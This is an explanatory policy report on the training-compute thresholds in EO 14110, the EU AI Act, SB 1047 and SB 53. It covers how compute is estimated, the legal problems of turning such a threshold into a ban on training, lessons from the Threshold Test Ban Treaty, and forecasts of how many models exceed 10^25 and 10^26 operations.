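# Compute and cost thresholds in EO 14110, the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53, and their use in defining a ban on AI training

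## What are the four instruments, and how is training compute measured?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers while processing text, images and other data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. For years, developers have made models more capable largely by using more compute to train them. Better data and methods also matter, so the link between compute and capability is loose. It is still close enough that lawmakers who wanted a rule for only the most powerful models have used a compute threshold, which is a number of operations above which the rule applies.

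Four legal texts from 2023 to 2025 use a training compute threshold: Executive Order 14110 in the United States, the European Union's AI Act, and two Californian bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Their drafters wanted reports, tests and safety plans from the developers of large models, and none of the four forbids training outright at any size. A ban on training would also have to define the training it forbids, and these texts are the obvious precedents for advocates of a pause in AI development.

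### The four texts and their present status

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and reaches companies only through them, so Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, told the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence. Companies had to report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", which is roughly a general model that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control. They had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the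 clusters' location and computing power. Biden also told the Secretary to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. The order's thresholds applied only until the Secretary defined better technical conditions.

EO 14110's thresholds have no legal force today because President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in section 2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Two months later, he wrote to the House of Representatives that an older national emergency over malicious cyber activity, on which the order's cloud clause relied, remained in effect, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

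The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU member state. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models sets two tiers of obligations. Every provider of such a model must, among other things, keep technical documentation and have a policy for complying with European copyright law. Providers of models "with systemic risk", the upper tier, must also assess and mitigate those risks, which according to the European Commission include risks to fundamental rights and safety and loss of control over the model. *Article 51*, on the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model has the capabilities of the upper tier once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

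These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission explained them a few weeks earlier in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The AI Office's full enforcement powers followed in August 2026, according to the timetable in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments, keeps the 10^25 presumption.

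California's two houses passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. It was by far the most demanding of the four instruments. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down promptly and fully, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for much beyond training and evaluation. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. For violations that did harm or imminently threatened public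 safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a milder successor, also by Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since the start of 2026, is a transparency law. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model above the threshold. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. "Large" frontier developers, with revenues above $500 million in the preceding year, must also publish and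 follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the Office summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use of their models. Penalties apply to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a penalty of 10 per cent of the compute cost would have come to $10 million even for a model that only just met the bill's cost test.

| Instrument | Compute threshold | Money test | Main duties triggered |
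|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training plans, protection of weights and red-team results to the federal government |
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | None | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; audits; no release at unreasonable risk |
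| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations | None for the model; developer's revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published risk framework |

Only SB 1047 includes a threshold for the cost of training compute. The $500 million threshold in SB 53 refers to company revenue and only determines how many duties a frontier developer has. The American compute threshold for general models is ten times the EU's, roughly because it was set above the models of 2023, while the EU's was meant to cover the largest of them.

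### What a pause would take from these texts

A pause on frontier training would be a period in which the law forbids developers to train models beyond a stated limit, probably one near the most capable models of the day, while people keep using existing models. Nobody can test a forbidden model because it does not exist yet, so the law has to define the limit by something that a developer knows before training and an inspector can check.

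California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the law's definitions need updating. The Department must consider whether a person can tell before training that a definition will apply, how complex the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. A ban's drafters could reasonably use the same criteria, and a count of operations comes closer to meeting them than most alternatives. A ban could draw more directly on SB 1047, whose "full shutdown" includes stopping the training of a covered model. The bill would also have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer was training. Reusing wording from these instruments has a practical advantage too, because officials and companies have already argued over it, and providers already keep compute estimates for the AI Office.

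### Operations, and operations per second

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, as a whole number multiplied by a power of a fixed base, much as scientific notation writes 0.00032 as 32 × 10^-5. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The Federal Register text of EO 14110 defines the term more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this would include storing a number, which the usual estimates leave out. All three American texts also count operations on whole numbers, called integer operations, which Article 51 of the EU AI Act does not mention.

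FLOP/s measures speed, in floating-point operations per second. EO 14110 and SB 1047 set thresholds in total operations for models and in speed for computing clusters, where the threshold is 10^20 operations per second. In the annex on training compute to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) takes 989 trillion FLOP/s as the peak speed of an H100, Nvidia's widely used AI chip, so a cluster at the threshold has about 101,000 of these chips. At peak speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Real training reaches perhaps 40 per cent of peak speed, so the same total takes about a month.

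### Estimating from the model's design

Nobody counts the operations one by one. The first of two common estimates needs only the number of parameters and the amount of training data, measured in tokens, the words or fragments of words into which developers cut text. For every token the computer makes a forward pass through the model to predict what comes next, and uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This costs about twice as much, because the computer has to carry the error back through each layer and also compute the correction to that layer's weights. Two operations forward and four back make six per parameter per token:

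training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, for this formula, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it the standard approximation.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, reports that it has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the training compute given in the paper. That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and 38 per cent of the American threshold of 10^26. The run passed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. Meta would have needed more than 41 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 with a model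 of this size.

The formula suits "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models instead, which send each token through a small part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters, meaning those that a given token uses. This choice can greatly change the estimate. For a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens, counting the active parameters gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds, while counting all of them gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both. The smaller figure is correct because inactive parameters aren't used in the computation. The Commission offers the short formula only for some dense language models. For other models, it gives a general formula that multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

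The formula also leaves out the computation used to compare each token with the others in its context, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats this computation as negligible if a model has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This looks like a mistake, because any model with a billion parameters passes that test. In the paper by Kaplan and colleagues, the condition concerns the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the omitted computation comes to about 4 per cent for texts of 8,192 tokens, but it would no longer be small for very long texts.

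### Estimating from the chips

The second estimate ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is always well below one, because chips wait for data and for each other, and large runs break down and restart. The Commission's annex includes a worked example for "Model H", an unnamed language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. The Commission multiplies this time by the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

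The same method can also check the estimate for Llama. Meta's model card, which Microsoft reproduces on Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. At peak speed, that would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. But according to Lockwood's technical notes on the model, *Llama 3.1*, each chip ran at between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP/s, or 38 to 43 per cent of peak. That lowers the total to between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10^25, which is 11 to 26 per cent higher than the estimate from the model's design. Meta's hours probably include interruptions and some work after the main run, which the design-based estimate leaves out.

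So the two methods roughly agree when someone has measured the utilisation, but an outsider would have to guess it. Using the Commission's figure of 50 per cent gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 45 per cent above the figure from parameters and tokens.

For small models the gap can be far wider. Model H appears, from its size and chip hours, to be Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. *UberWeb* uses the parameter formula to estimate that model's training compute at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, one twelfth of the Commission's figure for Model H. If they are the same model, low utilisation may explain part of the difference, and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a larger one, probably explains another part. Meta used larger Llama models to produce training targets for the small one, and running them takes chip time that the small model's parameter count does not reflect. The EU and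 California specify in different detail whether such work counts towards the total.

The two methods suit different users. A developer planning a run knows the number of parameters and tokens, and can calculate the total before buying any chip time. An inspector without access to the design may still be able to learn how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran, and estimate the total from those figures. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may use either method, or any other, as long as it documents its assumptions and the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. With that margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may actually be just above the 10^25 threshold, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may be just below it.

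Unlike the annex, the three American texts give neither a method for measuring compute nor a margin of error. SB 1047 let developers "reasonably" assess the cost of training, but it did not extend that wording to the number of operations. A California developer whose training run is near 10^26 operations therefore has to choose its own method. For a run with as many chip hours as Llama 3.1 405B, assuming 50 per cent utilisation instead of 40 adds 1.1 × 10^25 operations to the estimate, which is more than the EU threshold.

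## What must a legal definition do when it forbids training instead of triggering duties?

If a developer overestimates its training compute and wrongly concludes that a new model has passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, it will publish a transparency report that the law did not require. Under the California Legislature's text, a report from a company without large revenues contains little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the developer. The company can put this in a model card, which it would probably have written anyway. If 10^26 were the limit of a training ban, the same error would make the company give up a model it was allowed to train.

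Failing to cover a dangerous model is also more serious under a ban. If a transparency law misses such a model, regulators go without a report, and legislators can correct the definition the following year. California's legislators accepted a gap of this kind in SB 53, whose findings note that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. A ban leaves less time for correction, because once one developer has used a gap to train a model above the limit, the model exists, and competitors who obeyed the ban have good reason to demand the same treatment.

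SB 53's penalties are all civil, and only the Attorney General can seek them. A ban on training would need stronger penalties, quite possibly criminal ones, because a fine of $1 million will not deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model. Criminal penalties bring stricter rules on how clear a law must be and on who has to prove what.

### Fair notice

American courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to set the standard themselves. Courts tolerate more vagueness in some kinds of law than in others. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers had challenged the ordinance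 before the village enforced it. The Court explained that economic regulation gets a looser test because businesses have to plan, and can read the law or ask officials about it before they act. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties, and may tolerate more in a law that punishes only intentional conduct.

Most of this would help a training ban. A company about to start a run of 10^26 operations plans more carefully, and with more lawyers, than most businesses. But courts may tolerate less vagueness in a law with civil penalties than a drafter hopes. The village's penalty was nominally civil, a fine of $10 to $500 for each day of a first offence. The Court still thought that a relatively strict test might be appropriate, since the village had conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal". A court may have more reason to apply such a test to a training ban, which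 prohibits far more than a licence requirement does.

The Court was stricter still in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), which concerned deportation, a civil measure with grave consequences. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions, for a "crime of violence". Part of the statutory definition covered any felony that by its nature involves a substantial risk of physical force. Four justices applied the strictest vagueness standard because deportation is so severe, and a fifth, Neil Gorsuch, saw little reason to treat civil laws more leniently than criminal ones. The five struck down that part of the definition because it left unclear both how to measure the risk in an "ordinary" burglary and how much risk made a crime violent.

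Compute thresholds meet that standard fairly well. A number such as 10^26 sets an exact limit. The American texts prescribe no method of counting operations, which leaves some doubt about measurement, but a developer planning 10^28 operations knows it would exceed that limit. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that the law is vague for others. A ban defined by dangerous capabilities could reintroduce both of the uncertainties in *Dimaya*.

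A law can be broad without being vague. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that if a court had read the village's ordinance as a ban on all pipes, a seller of corncob pipes could not have called it unclear. Similarly, a ban on all training above 10^23 operations might be foolish, but its meaning would be plain. A vague ban would stop more research than its drafters intended because, as the Court has put it for decades, people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to when the boundary is unclear. The Court demands the most clarity from laws that threaten free speech, and a developer would probably argue that training a language model is a form of expression.

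### Doubtful words and doubtful facts

Under the rule of lenity, American judges resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if it remains after they have tried the usual methods of interpretation. SB 53 gives courts nearly the opposite instruction, which is to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". Suppose a criminal ban copied SB 53's definition, which counts the original training run and later fine-tuning but does not mention using an older model to write the training data. If a developer spent another 3 × 10^25 operations on that work, a court applying SB 53 could count them because doing so serves the act's purpose, but a court applying the ban should probably leave them out. The omission does little harm in SB 53, but it would give developers a lawful way around the ban.

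European law also requires clear definitions of offences and penalties. The EU's courts derive this requirement from Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bars convicting someone for an act that was not an offence when they committed it. The article also bars a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the act, and requires penalties to be proportionate to the offence. If an authority lowered a ban's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, it could forbid further training above the new threshold, but it could not punish a developer for a run that had already finished.

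Even if a ban is perfectly clear, U.S. prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt every fact necessary to constitute the crime, as the Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970). Legislatures cannot easily get around this by presuming one of those facts. The Court rejected a Maine rule that required a defendant charged with murder to show that he had acted in the heat of passion (*Mullaney v. Wilbur*, 1975) and a jury instruction that shifted the burden on intent to the defendant (*Francis v. Franklin*, 1985). But in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) it allowed New York to make defendants prove a defence, so how a legislature words the offence matters a great deal. A criminal ban in the United States could not presume that a model above a threshold has dangerous capabilities, as the EU AI Act does for its duties, and convict a developer who failed to disprove it. It could forbid the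 training itself, and perhaps require the developer to prove that a regulator had authorised the run.

European human rights law allows presumptions more readily. In July 1979 Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel of food from Zaire. He took a padlocked trunk with no name on it, although an airline official had advised him to leave it, and customs officers found 10 kilograms of cannabis under a false bottom. A parcel of food with his name on it turned up in Brussels. A French appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs because it had doubts about what he knew, but it upheld his smuggling conviction because French customs law deemed anyone in possession of contraband liable. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no breach of the presumption of innocence. It held that states may in principle punish "a simple or objective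 fact" regardless of intent or carelessness, and may use presumptions within reasonable limits that preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts had stayed within those limits because they weighed the evidence and would have acquitted Salabiaku if he had shown that he could not possibly have known what was in the trunk.

If an inspector finds that a data centre's cluster has performed a forbidden run, but not which customer or employee ordered it, a ban might need to presume that the operator was responsible. European courts could well uphold that presumption if the operator had a real chance to rebut it. An American prosecutor would do better with a separate offence of running a large cluster without keeping records of its users, because failing to keep the records would itself be the crime.

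Civil penalties remove some of these obstacles. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is a rule for criminal cases, lenity concerns penal statutes, and Article 49 concerns criminal offences. Fair notice also applies in civil cases, though usually less strictly. However, calling a penalty civil may not avoid the criminal rules. If one definition serves both civil and criminal penalties, American courts generally read it the same way for both, so lenity can affect civil cases too. In Europe, a "charge" has its own meaning under the European Convention on Human Rights, whatever national law calls it, according to *Presumption of innocence*, a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights. The guide adds that the presumption of innocence does not apply to confiscation without a conviction. An order to surrender a model's weights might therefore be easier to defend than a large fine, although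 the cases behind that rule are about the proceeds of crime.

### A ban with a number in it

The closest precedent for a ban with a numerical limit is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2007) recalled in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974* that diplomats wrote the text with the number left blank so that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev could agree on it at their Moscow summit. The drafters of a training ban could likewise settle what counts as training compute while politicians argue about the limit.

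A complete ban on nuclear tests would have been easier to define, because inspectors would only have had to detect an explosion, not measure its size. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) describes how the Soviet Union pressed for a complete ban in the 1980s and stopped its own tests for 18 months, but the Reagan administration refused. Universities and companies train small AI models every day, so a pause on AI could hardly set its limit at zero, and enforcing it would require measuring the size of training runs.

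Soviet negotiators raised the problem in the spring of 1974 that weapon designers can predict a yield only roughly, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a bomb that designers expect to yield 145 kilotons but that turns out to be stronger. By 1976 the two governments had an understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not violate the treaty, though either side could ask for consultations about them. They did not put a number on "slight", which was probably wise, because a published tolerance of ten kilotons would have raised the limit from 150 kilotons to 160. The United States also told the Soviet Union that it would review every small breach in case it was part of a wider attempt to escape the limit.

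A training ban has less need to excuse accidental breaches than a limit on nuclear tests does. Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion at 150 kilotons, but a developer can keep a running total of its operations and stop before the limit. The developer may still miscount, or use a counting method that an inspector disputes, so an error clause for training should address the method of counting. Allowing two breaches a year would be far too lenient if each could produce a new frontier model.

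The treaty's main problem was that each country had to measure the other's tests from a distance, largely from seismic waves, whose strength depends on the density of the rock and how much water it holds as well as on the bomb. The original protocol provided for an exchange of geological data and the yields of some tests for calibration, but neither country ratified the treaty for years. In 1976 both announced that they would respect the limit. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described Soviet violations as fact. Many seismologists disagreed. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula calibrated on American tests overstates Soviet yields. Similarly, an inspector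 who overestimates a cluster's utilisation will overstate how much compute a training run used.

A protocol of June 1990 resolved most of this with new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than sixteen years after it was signed. The protocol provides for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, which is less than a quarter of the limit. Above 50 kilotons it adds hydrodynamic measurement, in which instruments near the bomb time the shock wave as it spreads through the rock.

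The negotiators also worried about relabelling. Both countries had programmes to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, and a government could have called a large weapon test an excavation. President Gerald Ford did not ask the Senate to approve the 1974 treaty until a second treaty covered peaceful explosions. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a US government summary from 1976, explains that the first treaty would have been incomplete without the second. The second treaty applies the same 150-kiloton limit to each explosion. It also limits the combined yield of a group of explosions, and if that yield exceeds 150 kilotons, observers must be able to measure each explosion separately.

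### Six tests for a clause

California's legislators required a yearly review of SB 53's definitions that considers how early and simply they can be applied and whether outsiders can verify the result (section 22757.14(b)(3) to (5)). The California Department of Technology must give its first advice by January 2027. These criteria are too weak for a ban because they call for earlier and simpler determinations only "if possible". Under SB 53, a developer that learns it is covered after training but before deployment can still publish its report on time, but under a ban it would already have committed the offence.

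The corrected criteria, the legal rules and the treaty's history together give six tests for a clause in a training ban. The clause should be knowable in advance, defined by an act, verifiable by others, hard to evade by splitting or relabelling, stable when prices and markets move, and clear about measurement error.

A clause is knowable in advance if developers can apply it using information they have before they violate it. A planned number of parameters and tokens is enough. If a reinforcement learning run has no fixed length at the start, the developer can keep a running total instead. A clause that depends on the finished model's test results or an official's later decision would not be knowable in advance. A closely related requirement is stability. If what is forbidden depends partly on chip prices or a company's revenue, the same training run could be lawful in March and a crime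 in June without any change in the law. A deliberate amendment is less of a problem because the legislature can announce it and give developers time to adjust.

A ban has to define a prohibited act, mainly because of the rules on proof. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which describes a finished product and suits a duty to publish something about it. A ban has to identify the moment when somebody breaks the law, for example when a person performs a training operation that takes a model's total above the limit. A prosecutor can prove that from records, and *Salabiaku* suggests that European states could punish it without proving a bad motive. To stop a run earlier, the ban would also have to cover starting one with the intention of passing the limit. SB 53 already includes people who have started training and intend to use that much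 compute, but in a criminal case the prosecution would have to prove that intention, probably from training plans and orders for chip time.

The 1990 protocol offers useful proportions for verification by others. If a ban set its limit at 10^26 operations and copied them, inspectors could visit the site of any run planned to exceed 2.3 × 10^25 operations and measure more closely those planned to exceed 3.3 × 10^25. They would need evidence that does not come only from the developer, such as the number of chips in a building and the electricity those chips used.

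Computation is easier to split and relabel than bombs are. A developer could train two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and then merge them, or describe part of a run as evaluation or data generation. A ban needs an explicit rule on which computation to add together, because a court that resolves doubts in favour of the accused will not supply one. But each kind of computation that counts is one more thing an honest developer must track and predict, so making a clause harder to evade may also make it harder to apply in advance.

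Measurement error can leave a wide range of estimates around the limit where a developer could not be sure it was obeying the law and a prosecutor would struggle to prove it was not. If a ban at 10^26 operations used the 30 per cent margin that the European Commission allows for estimates under the AI Act, a careful developer would have to stop at an estimate of 7.7 × 10^25, because the true total could be 30 per cent higher. A prosecutor would need an estimate above 1.4 × 10^26, almost twice as high, to be confident that the true total had passed the limit. A legislature could close most of this gap by defining the forbidden total as the result of one counting formula written into the offence. The two sides could still disagree about inputs such as the number of training tokens, but records can usually settle that.

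## Where did the 10^25 and 10^26 lines come from, and which models do they catch now?

The White House set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023, and the EU's negotiators chose 10^25 less than six weeks later. EU officials have said which models they wanted to cover, but the American government seems never to have published a reason for its choice.

### A threshold drawn around GPT-4

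Training compute came up late in the negotiations over the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the law in 2021 with narrower systems in mind, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT days before the member states agreed their position in December 2022. In the final talks a year later, negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before settling on 10^25, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political agreement of 8 December 2023.

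The top of that range is 100,000 times the bottom, and where the threshold was set within it determined how many models would fall into the upper tier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a database of notable models kept by the research institute Epoch AI. By the end of 2023, the database listed 54 models above 10^23 operations, 19 above 10^24 and four above 10^25. The largest was Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them.

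The Commission defended its number that month in a Q&A, which EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. It said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". It argued that the capabilities of such models were not yet well enough understood, so it was reasonable to give their providers extra duties. It called the number of operations "a first proxy" for capabilities. But TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that officials also told journalists that legislators had not discussed whether the threshold would apply to particular models such as GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the officials who proposed the number had those models in mind and the politicians who approved it did not.

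The EU may have known the compute of those models only from outside estimates. Heim and Koessler (2024) found in *Training Compute Thresholds* that by July 2024 only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP. The figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were estimates.

The Commission's explanation gives a reason to watch the largest models of 2023 closely, but it is not evidence that danger begins at 10^25. Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, sets a higher standard, which is that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission's answers contain no argument that 10^25 meets that standard.

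The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the upper tier is meant for the most advanced models at any given time, and a model trained with 10^25 operations is no longer among them. The Commission's page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

### A number that Washington did not explain

EO 14110 does not explain why it uses 10^26, and there seems to be no official account of the choice elsewhere. The figure had appeared three months before the order in a paper on regulating frontier AI by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They suggested that a simple rule could treat any foundation model trained with more than, "for example", 10^26 operations as potentially dangerous enough to regulate. The White House may have taken its number from this paper or from the people who wrote it.

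Heim and Koessler offer their own rationale, based on where a threshold falls relative to the current frontier. A regulator can target models above the frontier, at it, or just below it, and in 2024 these three tiers began at about 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations. EO 14110's threshold was set above the frontier. Models in that tier are the hardest to predict, and only a few companies can afford to train them, so the government can concentrate on a handful of cases. But a threshold that high may miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

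Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the compute for a training run would cost about $10 million at the EU's threshold and $104 million at the American one. He thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run but that many had spent more than $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected.

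California's legislators kept the 10^26 threshold from EO 14110. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill for its members, says the bill targets models so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist". This was probably no longer true when SB 53 repeated the threshold in September 2025, because Epoch's estimates had put two publicly available models above 10^26 by April of that year.

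### How many models are above each threshold

Clark's prediction has held up, at least for the number of models. Epoch's count of models above 10^25 rose from four at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later and over 30 by June 2025. Epoch's estimates also put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, above 10^26. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026.

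The current total can therefore only be estimated roughly, from forecasts. Kumar and Manning start with all the compute that companies will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and past growth (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assume that 40 per cent of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They also assume that each year's largest model takes between 5 and 50 per cent of that training compute.

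They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, 90 per cent of training compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range containing 90 per cent of the results.

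| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

All the counts from 2020 to 2023 fall within the method's ranges, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning used data from the same years to build it. The ranges don't account for the error from models missing from Epoch's database, though few of those are likely to be near the frontier.

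These counts include models that the laws don't cover. Some will never be available in Europe or America, and some may generate only images or video, which may put them outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. More important for a ban, Kumar and Manning count only released models. A ban on training would also apply to failed runs, research models and models that a company keeps for its own use, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

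Based on the forecast's medians, a ban at 10^25 would have prevented about 120 releases by the end of 2028 if it had begun in January 2026. A ban at 10^26 would have prevented about 74 of them. Either ban would do more than stop AI from advancing. If about two dozen released models are above 10^26 by the end of 2026, a ban at that threshold would stop companies from training same-sized replacements for models they already sell. A pause meant only to keep the frontier where it is would need a higher threshold, possibly close to 10^27, although improving algorithms are a reason to set it lower.

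Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest existing model. On their median forecast, a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. It would be of little use in a ban, because once companies are barred from training larger models, the largest model stays the same and the threshold stops moving. The threshold would also depend on the training compute of one company's model, which the company may not have disclosed.

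### When outsiders disagree

SB 53's definition has been in force since January 2026, and outsiders still disagree about whether any model meets it. The Brookings commentary *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current foundation model meets the definition, because the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. It cites no source for this.

Meta's July 2024 figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within a factor of three of the threshold, and even one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. So the claim about orders of magnitude was wrong more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53. The claim that no model is above the threshold contradicts Epoch's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4. It is also hard to reconcile with the commentary's statement that about five to eight companies fall under the law. SB 53 covers only developers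 that have trained or started training a model above the threshold, so if no such model existed, all of those companies would have to be partway through training their first.

Epoch is much more likely to be right, because it estimates each model's compute separately and the Brookings claim conflicts with Meta's figure. But Epoch's figures are estimates, and a prosecutor could hardly use them to convict xAI. SB 53 does little to settle the question publicly, because developers don't have to state a model's training compute in their transparency reports.

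This disagreement is about models that companies have announced and sold. Outsiders would know much less about a forbidden run, which would have no launch, model card or test scores. A legislature that wanted to set the limit just above the largest existing model would first have to make developers report their compute totals, in confidence if necessary. The EU already requires providers to notify the AI Office of models above 10^25, so its officials should know more about the current frontier than the public does.

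### The case against compute as a measure of danger

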